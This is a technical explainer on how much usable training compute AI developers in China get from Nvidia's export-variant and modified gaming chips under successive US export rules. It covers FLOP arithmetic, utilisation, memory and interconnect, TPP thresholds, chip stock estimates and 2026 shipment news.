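# Training Frontier Models on Downgraded Export Chips and Modified Gaming GPUs

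## What training asks of a chip and how export rules measure one

Since October 2022 the United States has limited which AI chips companies may sell to customers in China. The limits are numerical, so chip makers can design chips to meet them, and Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has done so several times. Its H800 and H20 are export variants, which are versions of a flagship data-centre chip with one or more capabilities reduced to meet an export rule. Its RTX 4090D is a gaming card that Nvidia slowed for the same reason. Workshops have also refitted gaming cards with more memory than the maker installed.

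A below-threshold chip is one whose specifications fell under an export limit in force when it was sold, even if the limit has since changed. Developers have trained large models on such chips. Analysts need to know how much usable training compute a programme loses if these are the best chips it can get. The loss depends on arithmetic speed, which the export rules measure, and on memory, the links between chips and the efficiency of the run, which the rules measure inconsistently or not at all.

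### The arithmetic of a training step

A language model consists mostly of matrices of numbers, called parameters or weights. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training repeats the same step many thousands of times, each time on another batch of text. In the forward pass, the chips multiply the tokens' numerical representations by the weights, layer after layer, to predict each next token. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse to compute each weight's gradient, which is how much a small change in that weight would change the prediction error. A procedure called the optimiser then uses the gradients to adjust the weights.

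Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition of decimal numbers, and one such operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation). A rule of thumb gives the total. In the forward pass each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass involves two matrix multiplications of the same size, one to obtain the gradients of the weights and another to carry the error back to the layer before, which makes 4 more. So:

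training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The rule counts only active parameters because mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts, and the unused weights require no arithmetic for that token. The rule omits the comparisons between tokens in a model's attention layers, which become significant when passages are long. It also omits the optimiser's work, which is small because it happens once per batch, not once per token. For a model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

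### Peak speed, and the share of it that a run achieves

A chip's peak is the number of FLOP per second (FLOP/s) it would do if every arithmetic unit were busy on every clock cycle. In Nvidia's data-centre chips, most of that peak comes from tensor cores, units that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Each first-generation tensor core, introduced in 2017, did 64 multiply-accumulates per cycle, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). A multiply-accumulate is a multiplication followed by an addition, so datasheets count it as two operations.

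A chip's peak speed depends on the format in which it stores numbers. BF16 uses 16 bits per number, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4; fewer bits allow faster arithmetic but cause larger rounding errors. The H100, Nvidia's flagship of 2022, peaks at 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 and 1,979 trillion in FP8. Datasheets often list double these figures, but the doubled figures apply only to "sparse" matrices, where at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. Large training runs ordinarily use dense matrices, so estimates of training compute should exclude the sparse figures.

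No training run reaches its chips' stated peak, because chips wait for data and for one another. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the run's useful arithmetic, calculated with the 6-FLOP rule, as a share of that peak. Useful arithmetic excludes repeated work, such as recomputing intermediate results that engineers discarded to save memory.

An MFU figure means little unless the reader knows which peak it refers to. An H100 that does 400 trillion useful FLOP/s has an MFU of 40 per cent against its BF16 peak, but 20 per cent against either its FP8 peak or its sparse BF16 peak. An analyst who multiplies the 40 per cent in a developer's report by the FP8 peak on a datasheet will overestimate the compute by a factor of two.

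With the right peak, the sum is short:

usable training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s × MFU × running time

At 40 per cent of the BF16 peak, 10,000 H100s finish the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP run in a little under 18 days. The H20 peaks at 148 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, so 10,000 of them take about 117 days at the same MFU. They amount to about 1,500 H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same training work in the same time. The assumption of equal MFU is doubtful, because a slower processor spends less of its time waiting if its memory and links are as fast as before, and a processor with reduced links may spend more.

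### Memory, links and the division of work

Memory capacity sets the minimum number of chips needed to train a model. In a commonly used training recipe, each parameter takes 16 bytes: 2 for the weight in BF16, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that the optimiser keeps. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore takes 1.6 terabytes, which would fill twenty 80-gigabyte H100s and leave no room for intermediate results. For a mixture-of-experts model, this calculation uses the total number of parameters, not just the active ones, because the chips have to hold every expert.

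Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip reads and writes its own memory. Data-centre chips have used high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked beside the processor, since 2016, while gaming cards use a cheaper and slower kind called GDDR. Bandwidth usually matters less in training than in inference, which is the running of a finished model. In training, a chip that has fetched a block of weights can apply it to thousands of tokens before it needs the next one. During inference, the model produces its answer one token at a time, and the chip fetches the weights again for each. The think tank IFP therefore treats arithmetic as the usual bottleneck in training and memory bandwidth as the usual bottleneck in inference (*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, 2025).

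Interconnect means the links that carry data between chips. Inside a server, these are Nvidia's NVLink or the slower PCIe; between servers, they are InfiniBand or Ethernet. How much slow links delay training depends on which of four main ways engineers use to divide the model among the chips.

In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and works on its own share of the batch. Once per step, they exchange and average their gradients so that every copy receives the same update. Tensor parallelism divides each weight matrix among several chips, so each chip computes part of every layer's output. The chips exchange and add up partial results several times in every layer, so engineers usually keep this traffic on the fast links inside one server.

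Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a run of consecutive layers. A chip sends the outputs of its last layer to the next chip in the forward pass and receives the corresponding error signal in the backward pass. This traffic is fairly light, but chips sit idle while the pipeline fills and drains. Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. At each mixture-of-experts layer, a token's intermediate result travels to the chips that hold its experts and back, so nearly every chip in the group sends data to nearly every other.

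Large runs combine several of these. A cut in NVLink speed therefore slows tensor and expert parallelism most, and engineers can recover some of the lost performance by relying more on the other two.

### October 2022: arithmetic and interconnect together

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes US export rules, issued its first controls on AI chips in October 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) applied only to chips that met two conditions. First, the chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, had to equal 4,800 or more. A chip reaches that threshold with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. Second, the chip had to transfer data to and from other chips, excluding its memory, at a combined rate of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more.

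The export control applied only to chips that reached both the arithmetic limit and the bandwidth limit, so a maker could avoid it by reducing either. Nvidia's H800 kept the H100's tensor-core speed, more than three times the arithmetic limit, but was legal to export because Nvidia had cut its NVLink bandwidth to 400 GB/s.

### October 2023: total processing performance and density

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in a second *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips outside the limits "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". It replaced the interconnect condition with two measures of arithmetic performance.

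Total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulates in trillions per second. Datasheets already count a multiply-accumulate as two operations, so TPP is the datasheet's dense throughput in trillions of operations per second times the bit length. If a chip supports several formats, the highest result counts. After commenters pointed out that the 2022 wording allowed more than one calculation, the Bureau redefined bit length as the length of the longest input to the multiplication. The earlier rule had counted outputs as well.

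Because TPP multiplies speed by bit length, it is the same for every format as long as halving the bits doubles the speed. This holds for the H100, whose TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 in FP8 and practically the same in BF16, but it can fail on newer chips. IFP reports that Nvidia's B300 does FP4 arithmetic three times as fast as FP8, so its TPP is based on FP4. As of December 2025, no frontier developer was known to train large models at full FP4 speed, so TPP overstates such a chip's advantage in training.

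Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's die area in square millimetres, counting only logic dies with modern, non-planar transistors. The Bureau added it because a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips, each under the TPP limit, to match the computing power of a chip over it.

The export rules use TPP and density to set four thresholds. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 19.4. The H20 uses the same die with much of its arithmetic hardware disabled. It performs 296 trillion FP8 operations per second, for a TPP of 296 × 8 = 2,368 and a density of about 2.9.

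| Control line, October 2023 | H100 (TPP 15,832; density 19.4) | H20 (TPP 2,368; density 2.9) |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Over | Under by half |
| TPP of 1,600 or more, and density of 5.92 or more | Over | Under on density |
| TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800, and density from 1.6 to below 5.92 | Already controlled | Under on TPP, by 32 points |
| TPP of 1,600 or more, and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Already controlled | Under on density, by 0.3 |

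The TPP limit of 2,400 constrains the H20 more tightly than the density limit of 3.2, which would have allowed a TPP of about 2,600 on a die of its size. The H20's TPP is 1.3 per cent below the 2,400 limit. Neither measure includes memory or interconnect, so Nvidia could give the chip fast memory and full-speed NVLink.

A data-centre chip over either of the first two of the four lines needed a licence for export to China, which the Bureau would refuse by default. For data-centre chips over only the last two, the Bureau created an exception under which the seller notifies the government and waits 25 days for an objection. The Bureau said that "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still train large AI systems on these weaker chips, acknowledging that a buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them, at a higher cost.

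The rules treat gaming cards separately. The control does not apply to a chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres if the chip's TPP is below 4,800, whatever its performance density. The RTX 4090D stays below that threshold. For gaming cards at 4,800 or above, the seller can use the notification procedure.

### April 2025: a licence requirement for the H20

The government restricted H20 exports to China without changing the published limits. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence for China, as would any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of them. Nvidia disclosed the requirement in a securities filing the following week. A chip can therefore pass all four tests in the table and still need a licence. By December 2025, according to IFP, the government had approved H20 exports only in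 limited quantities.

### January 2026: case-by-case review for the H200 class

The next change loosened the restrictions. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25 per cent fee to the government, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. The H200 has the H100's processor with more and faster memory, so its TPP is also 15,832. That is 6.7 times the H20's, somewhat more than IFP's "almost 6x".

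The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the announcement into effect on 15 January. For exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth, counting both HBM and GDDR, below 6,500 GB/s. The H200, at 4,800 GB/s, is well below the bandwidth limit.

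A seller's exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent, by aggregate TPP, of what it has shipped to American customers for domestic use. The seller must certify that the exports will not delay American orders, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of each shipment. Applicants must also state the product's interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power, so the government now collects most of the quantities needed to estimate training compute.

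Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the change cuts the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times, although the chips they call uncontrolled still require a licence for every sale. They also show that 16-bit speed in Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled about every 1.43 years. A chip with a fixed TPP therefore becomes half as fast relative to the flagship in that time, so any fixed limit needs revisiting.

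### November 2026: compute at a distance

The newest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers rented compute. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to supply controlled chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s. The firm lists no change to the chip limits among the rule's main changes. The rule also formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the government never enforced.

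Aggregate TPP sums only the chips' peak arithmetic performance. By this measure, 6.7 H20s equal one H100, and an H800 equals an H100 even though Nvidia cut the H800's link bandwidth by more than half. Whether these equivalences hold in a real training run depends on the MFU each chip achieves.

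## Listing the chips a programme can obtain

An estimate of training compute starts with a list of chips. Each entry needs the chip's arithmetic rates, memory and interconnect, and the quantity that the programme holds or can expect to receive. The specifications mostly come from a careful reading of datasheets. Quantities are harder to estimate because by 2026 both the US and Chinese governments were restricting the trade, so a chip with an American licence and a willing buyer could still be stuck in a Hong Kong warehouse.

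### Reading the specifications

Aggregator sites often compare figures that measure different things. Nvidia sells the H100 both as an SXM module, which mounts on a server board with full NVLink, and as a PCIe card, which fits an ordinary slot and runs slower on half the power. In dense BF16, the module does 989 trillion FLOP/s and the card 756 trillion, and the sparse rates are double. A table may therefore list the H20, at 148 trillion, as 20 per cent of an H100 (PCIe, dense), 15 per cent (SXM, dense) or 7.5 per cent (SXM, sparse). For training, 15 per cent is the right figure, because the H20 goes into SXM servers and large runs use dense matrices.

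Link speeds can mislead in a similar way. Nvidia counts traffic in both directions, so it lists the H100's NVLink at 900 GB/s. *Chip Specifications*, a hardware table from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists the same link at 450 GB/s, apparently counting one direction. The H800's 400 GB/s counts both directions, so Nvidia cut the link speed by 56 per cent, not the 11 per cent that a comparison with 450 GB/s would suggest.

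A single chip can have more than one rate. SemiAnalysis lists the B300 at 2,250 trillion BF16 FLOP/s in an eight-chip server and 2,500 trillion in the 72-chip rack that Nvidia sells as the GB300. On gaming cards, the rate also depends on the accumulation precision, which is the precision the chip uses to add up the products in a matrix multiplication. The RTX 4090D performs 588 trillion FP8 operations per second with 16-bit accumulation and 294 trillion with 32-bit accumulation, and the export measure uses the higher figure.

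The table gives dense rates in trillions of FLOP/s and link speeds as the total for both directions, using the SXM version of each chip where one exists. Rubin is the processor in Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, the company's newest flagship line as of December 2026, and its figures are those Nvidia announced in January 2026. A dash means that the chip has no hardware for the format or that no reliable figure is available.

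| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Interconnect | Chip power | Limit Nvidia designed it to meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM | 989 | 1,979 | — | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | NVLink, 900 GB/s | 700 W | None |
| H200 SXM | 989 | 1,979 | — | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | NVLink, 900 GB/s | 700 W | None |
| B300 SXM | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 268 GB | 8 TB/s | NVLink, 1,800 GB/s | 1,100 W | None |
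| Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | NVLink, 3,600 GB/s | — | None |
| H800 SXM | 989 | 1,979 | — | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | NVLink, 400 GB/s | 700 W | October 2022: links below 600 GB/s |
| H20 | 148 | 296 | — | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | NVLink, 900 GB/s | 400 W | October 2023: TPP below 2,400, density below 3.2 |
| RTX 4090D | 147 | 294 to 588 | — | 24 GB | 1.01 TB/s | PCIe 4.0, 64 GB/s | 425 W | October 2023: TPP below 4,800 for gaming cards |
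| RTX 5090D | 148 to 210 | under 600 | 1,188 | 32 GB | 1.79 TB/s | PCIe 5.0, 128 GB/s | 575 W | Same as the RTX 4090D |
| RTX 5090D V2 | 148 to 210 | under 600 | 1,188 | 24 GB | 1.34 TB/s | PCIe 5.0, 128 GB/s | 575 W | The same, and the 2025 memory-bandwidth limit |
| RTX PRO 6000D | under 300 | under 600 | under 1,200 | 84 GB | 1.40 TB/s | PCIe 5.0, 128 GB/s | — | October 2023 arithmetic limits and the 2025 memory-bandwidth limit |
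| RTX PRO 5500 | under 300 | under 600 | under 1,200 | 84 GB | 1.40 TB/s | PCIe 5.0, 128 GB/s | 600 W | Same as the RTX PRO 6000D |

Entries marked "under" are ceilings calculated from the export limits. A TPP of 4,800 corresponds to 300 trillion operations per second in 16-bit formats, 600 trillion in 8-bit and 1,200 trillion in 4-bit. If the Commerce Department classes the RTX PRO 6000D as a data-centre product, its TPP would have to stay below 2,400, which would halve its ceilings.

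The power column lists the power draw of the chip alone. IFP estimates that an eight-chip H200 server draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip, compared with the 700 watts in the table.

### What Nvidia removed from each chip

Besides slowing the H800's links, Nvidia removed nearly all of the chip's capacity for 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for language models. A language model that fits on one chip therefore trains just as fast on an H800 as on an H100.

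For the H20, Nvidia instead cut the H100's tensor arithmetic by 85 per cent, kept NVLink at the full 900 GB/s, and raised memory from 80 to 96 gigabytes and memory bandwidth by about a fifth. Some aggregator tables wrongly list the H20 without NVLink, which makes the chip's strongest feature for large clusters look like a weakness. In November 2023, only weeks after the second export rule, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) wrote in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that Nvidia already had samples and would begin mass production within a month. They described the new chips as "perfectly straddling the line" on peak performance and performance density. They also calculated that one of them would run trained language models over 20 per cent faster than the H100, which its faster memory makes possible.

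The RTX 4090D has 14,592 of Nvidia's general-purpose CUDA cores, against 16,384 in the ordinary RTX 4090, and proportionally fewer tensor cores. This lowers the TPP from about 5,285 to 4,707, which is 2 per cent under the limit for gaming cards. Its BF16 rate is practically the same as the H20's, but the H20 has four times the memory, four times the memory bandwidth and fourteen times the link speed. A list that records only BF16 arithmetic would omit these differences.

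Nvidia kept all 21,760 of the RTX 5090's CUDA cores in the RTX 5090D and slowed its tensor arithmetic instead. The advertised sparse FP4 rate is 2,375 trillion operations per second, down from 3,352 trillion. The dense rate is half that, and multiplying it by 4 bits gives a TPP of 4,750, again just under the limit. The card's BF16 speed is less certain without a measurement on a real card. The ordinary RTX 5090 runs BF16 with 32-bit accumulation at about 210 trillion FLOP/s, a TPP of only 3,352, so Nvidia had no legal need to slow it. If Nvidia slowed every format equally, the RTX 5090D's rate is 148 trillion.

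Later cards lost memory as well. The April 2025 licence requirement covered memory bandwidth, and press reports that year put the limit at about 1.4 TB/s. In August 2025 Nvidia released a second version of the RTX 5090D with a quarter less memory and a quarter less bandwidth, which put it under the limit at 1.34 TB/s. The RTX PRO 6000D, a professional card for China, is also just under the limit at 1,398 GB/s. It has one-eighth less memory and bandwidth than its unrestricted counterpart, which has 96 GB and 1,597 GB/s according to Nvidia's datasheet for the *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition*.

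The RTX PRO 5500 followed in September 2026. *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7* (Lilly, 2026) lists 21,760 CUDA cores, 84 gigabytes of memory and a power rating of 600 watts. Its memory bandwidth is again 1,398 GB/s, according to *84GB GDDR7！英伟达RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell专业显卡登场* (中华网, 2026), a page on the Chinese portal China.com. Nvidia sells the card for workstations, and the same page says Nvidia designed it for rack-mounted ones, which are physically similar to servers.

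None of these gaming and professional cards has NVLink. That is no concession to the export rules, since the unrestricted versions lack it too.

### The stock of H800s and H20s

Nvidia could sell the H800 to China only until the October 2023 rule took effect. Nobody has published a dependable count of H800s. IFP estimates that customers worldwide had installed 900,000 H100s and H800s by the end of 2023 but does not separate the two, so analysts have to rely on what each company has disclosed about its own clusters.

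IFP estimates a total of about 1.46 million H20 chips by the end of 2025, adding an estimate of production to one of sales. SemiAnalysis estimates that Nvidia made one million H20s in 2024. IFP gets the other 460,000 by dividing $5.25 billion of H20 revenue in the first two quarters of 2025 by a price of $11,500. It then treats the sum as installed chips.

1.4 million is a reasonable upper estimate for China, but the true number may be well below it, for two reasons. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion in the spring of 2025 for H20 stock and purchase commitments that the licence requirement had left without buyers. And about $650 million of the $5.25 billion came from a customer outside China, which is some 57,000 chips at IFP's price.

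The full 1.46 million chips are equivalent to only about 218,000 H100s at equal utilisation. They are spread across every company that bought them and shared between training and inference, so any single programme has only part of that total.

The United States agreed in the summer of 2025 to license the H20 again, but IFP reports that by December 2025 Chinese regulators had banned imports of both the H20 and the RTX PRO 6000D, ostensibly to promote domestic alternatives. The bans do not affect chips already in Chinese data centres, so the H20 belongs on the list as a fixed stock, limited to the number a company had received by then.

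### The H200 from licence to halt

President Trump opened the way for H200 sales to China in December 2025. Chinese companies wanted the chips, but Beijing extended its restrictions to the H200. IFP had not predicted this and had expected Chinese companies to buy significant volumes. It noted that China had no competing chip and had not yet restricted the H200, and calculated that the H200 had about 32 per cent more processing power and 50 per cent more memory bandwidth than Huawei's Ascend 910C, the best Chinese design.

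The US government approved H200 sales to ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But on 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's under secretary for industry and security, told a House committee that "there have been minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, reported that the "very small quantity" Kessler described included exports to Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

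China let in its first H200 deliveries in August, to ByteDance and Tencent, with officials deciding case by case. James (2026) explained in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the American licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the mainland. Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* that Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China a week later.

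A Reuters story of 6 November, published by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), gives the fullest account of where the chips went. Two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to approve large imports. One person said several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in the preceding months. Small additional quantities had arrived through intermediaries. The story also cites a July report by *The Information* that Chinese officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, for training, and wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference.

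If the stockpile is real, it can do nearly three times as much arithmetic as all the H20s in IFP's count, but Nvidia's revenue gives a reason to doubt its size. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H200, H800 and H20, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. For 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, about a third of the price of an H20. Even at the H20's price of $11,500, the revenue would cover only 209,000 chips. Earlier quarters cannot make up the difference, since Kessler found almost no exports by mid-July. Nvidia may not yet have booked the revenue on chips in storage, some of the chips may have come from other sellers, or the two people may be wrong. The revenue does fit the smaller figure, since at an assumed $25,000 per chip it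 would pay for 96,000 chips, roughly what ten companies would hold at 10,000 each.

On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China" and that the company's forecast included none. AsiaOne notes that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Her statement also covers the H20, a Hopper chip that needs a licence. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that China had already been refusing most deliveries. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the outlet that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on Nvidia.

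Jensen Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November, six days after the announcement. He had lobbied for the H200 licences, so a reversal would not be surprising. By 2 December he was again defending licensed sales as a way to preserve American influence (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). The next day senators of both parties questioned him about chip smuggling and Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). No report of renewed shipments had appeared by then. An estimate made in December 2026 should assume no new H200s from Nvidia, but that assumption should be checked again before it is used for 2027.

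### What was still on sale in December 2026

With Hopper shipments stopped, the RTX PRO 5500 became one of the most powerful Nvidia products that Chinese companies could still order. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent asked for more than three million, at about $11,400 each, and total orders from China exceeded six million, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg.

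Nvidia cannot make nearly that many. One of Reuters' sources said that Nvidia had told partners to expect 5 to 10 per cent of what they had requested. For six million cards, that is 300,000 to 600,000. Another source said that Nvidia could produce at most three million in 2027 for the whole world. A later Tom's Hardware report, *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, gives a lower figure. One per cent of $70 billion buys about 61,000 cards.

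The two reports differ by a factor of five to ten, and an analyst has little basis for choosing between them. In both, deliveries are far below orders. At the card's BF16 ceiling, 600,000 cards would equal at most 182,000 H100s in peak arithmetic, and 61,000 cards would equal at most 18,500, before counting any loss from the lack of NVLink. Beijing could also restrict this card, as it did the RTX PRO 6000D.

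Some programmes also use chips outside mainland China, which a list of chips inside the country would miss. Chinese companies have rented flagship accelerators abroad, and IFP describes DeepSeek as owning H800s while using Blackwell chips, the generation of the B200 and B300, through the cloud. Technopolis News writes that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's export-banned Grace Blackwell systems, but the article does not describe the signs, so the "every" deserves caution. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer it cites, thought the training might have taken place in data centres outside China, an arrangement that the November 2026 rule on remote access restricts. Rented chips belong in a separate entry, with the date access began and, if the new rule ended it, the date it stopped.

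### Two mistakes in making the list

Counting approvals as deliveries is a common mistake. Ten companies with licences for up to 100,000 H200s each could have received a million in total. About 600,000 may have reached Hong Kong, Beijing may approve fewer than 200,000, and companies appear to have obtained only tens of thousands. News stories have described each of these figures as H200s for China, although the largest is at least ten times the smallest.

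The H800 was once legal to export, but it has been far over the limits since the 2023 rule and Nvidia no longer sells it, so it is a mistake to list it as a chip that a programme can still buy. H800s that a company bought in 2023 still count in full, but there will be no new ones to add.

The table describes an invented company that owns 5,000 H800s and 50,000 H20s, has a licence for 100,000 H200s, of which 10,000 have arrived, and has ordered 500,000 RTX PRO 5500s. The right-hand columns convert the chips to H100-equivalents by their peak BF16 rates, using the ceiling of 300 trillion FLOP/s for the RTX PRO 5500.

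| Chip | Careless list | Chips in hand | H100-equivalents, careless list | H100-equivalents in hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 25,000 (5,000 owned, 20,000 assumed purchases) | 5,000 | 25,000 | 5,000 |
| H20 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| H200 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| RTX PRO 5500 | 500,000 | 0 | 151,700 | 0 |
| Total | | | 284,200 | 22,500 |

The careless list overstates the company's compute by a factor of nearly 13, even though every entry is based on a real licence or order, or on a chip that was once legal. If Nvidia fills 5 to 10 per cent of the order in 2027, the company will gain 25,000 to 50,000 cards, equivalent to at most 7,600 to 15,200 H100s. A forecast for 2027 should include these cards and state the uncertainty, but a count for December 2026 should leave them out.

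## Comparing arithmetic speed in the formats used for training

An analyst who has listed a programme's chips needs each chip's peak dense rate in the format the programme trains in, with running totals kept as precisely as training requires.

The choice between BF16 and FP8 hardly affects speed comparisons among Nvidia's Hopper data-centre chips. The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's speed in BF16 (148 against 989 trillion FLOP/s). The ratio is the same in FP8, where both chips are twice as fast. The H800 matches the H100 in both formats. The number of H100s needed to match a stock of H800s and H20s is therefore the same whether all the chips use BF16 or all use FP8.

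The format matters more for the absolute amount of compute, for gaming cards and for comparisons with newer flagships. If a developer has not disclosed its format, BF16 is the cautious assumption for runs up to 2025. IFP reports that developers were then only beginning to adopt FP8 and still trained most models in 16-bit formats.

### Why gaming cards lose half their advertised speed

Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of products, often thousands of them. A tensor core can keep the running total in 16 or 32 bits. FP16, the usual 16-bit format for this purpose, has 11 significant binary digits, so it cannot store 2,049 and rounds it to 2,048. A chip that added 4,096 ones one at a time in FP16 would therefore get stuck at 2,048, half the right answer. Tensor cores add products in groups, which reduces the error but does not remove it. Training normally requires a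 32-bit total, which has 24 significant binary digits.

Nvidia's data-centre chips reach their full rated speed with 32-bit accumulation, but its gaming cards do not. For the ordinary RTX 4090, the GPU rental company Vast.ai lists 330.3 trillion FLOP/s in FP16 with 16-bit accumulation and 165.2 trillion with 32-bit accumulation (*RTX 4090*). It lists BF16 only with 32-bit accumulation, at the lower rate. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes the same restriction on the newer RTX 5090 as artificial, because the card's tensor cores could otherwise run twice as fast.

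Published FP8 speeds for the RTX 4090 differ. Vast.ai gives 660.6 trillion FLOP/s for both kinds of accumulation, whereas HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 Full Specs* gives 330.3 trillion with 32-bit accumulation. The lower figure is more credible because it is twice the card's BF16 rate, the same ratio that Luo and colleagues list for the RTX 5090.

The BF16 rate of the RTX 4090D follows from its core count:

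165.2 × 14,592 ÷ 16,384 ≈ 147 trillion FLOP/s

This assumes that both cards run at the same clock speed. The result is within 1 per cent of the H20's 148 trillion.

The export measure, TPP, overstates the RTX 4090D's BF16 training speed by a factor of two. The card's TPP of 4,707 comes from FP8 with 16-bit accumulation, whereas the BF16 rate available for training would give 147 × 16, or about 2,350. The card therefore has twice the TPP of an H20 but about the same BF16 speed. Converting 100 of these cards by TPP gives 30 H100-equivalents, while converting them by BF16 speed gives 15.

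Advertised figures differ from the training rate more than TPP does. Nvidia's product page for the *GeForce RTX 5090* lists 3,352 trillion AI operations per second, 16 times the card's dense BF16 rate.

| What the figure counts on an RTX 5090 | Trillion operations per second |
|---|---|
| FP4, sparse (the advertised figure) | 3,352 |
| FP4, dense | 1,676 |
| FP8, dense, 16-bit accumulation | 838 |
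| FP8, dense, 32-bit accumulation | 419 |
| BF16, dense, 32-bit accumulation | 209.5 |

The new card's advertised figure is about two and a half times the RTX 4090's 1,321 trillion operations per second, but it is for FP4, which the older card lacks, while the RTX 4090's is for FP8. In FP8 the new card is only 27 per cent faster, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive*. That comparison uses sparse figures for both cards, and the difference is also 27 per cent for dense arithmetic with 32-bit accumulation.

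Nvidia does not apply the halving to every card with gaming-type memory. Luo and colleagues list the RTX PRO 6000, a professional card, at 503.8 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 and exactly double that in FP8, both with 32-bit accumulation, so its TPP is the same in either format. The estimate for the RTX PRO 5500, the professional card that Chinese companies were ordering in late 2026, depends on whether Nvidia halved its rate. If it accumulates at full speed like the PRO 6000, its BF16 rate could be just under 300 trillion FLOP/s, twice the H20's. If the rate is halved as on gaming cards, the limit is about 150 trillion. Until someone publishes a measurement, estimates should include both figures.

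### How FP8 training works

FP8 doubles a chip's peak rate, but a programme gains from it only if the model learns as well as it would in BF16. The more precise of the two common FP8 formats, E4M3, has one sign bit, four exponent bits and three fraction bits. Its largest value is 448, and it can store 256 and 288 but no value between them.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3 mostly in FP8 on H800s and described the method in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The training software keeps a master copy of every weight in 32 bits. For the three large multiplications in a linear layer, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, it makes temporary FP8 copies of the inputs and produces the result in BF16 or 32 bits.

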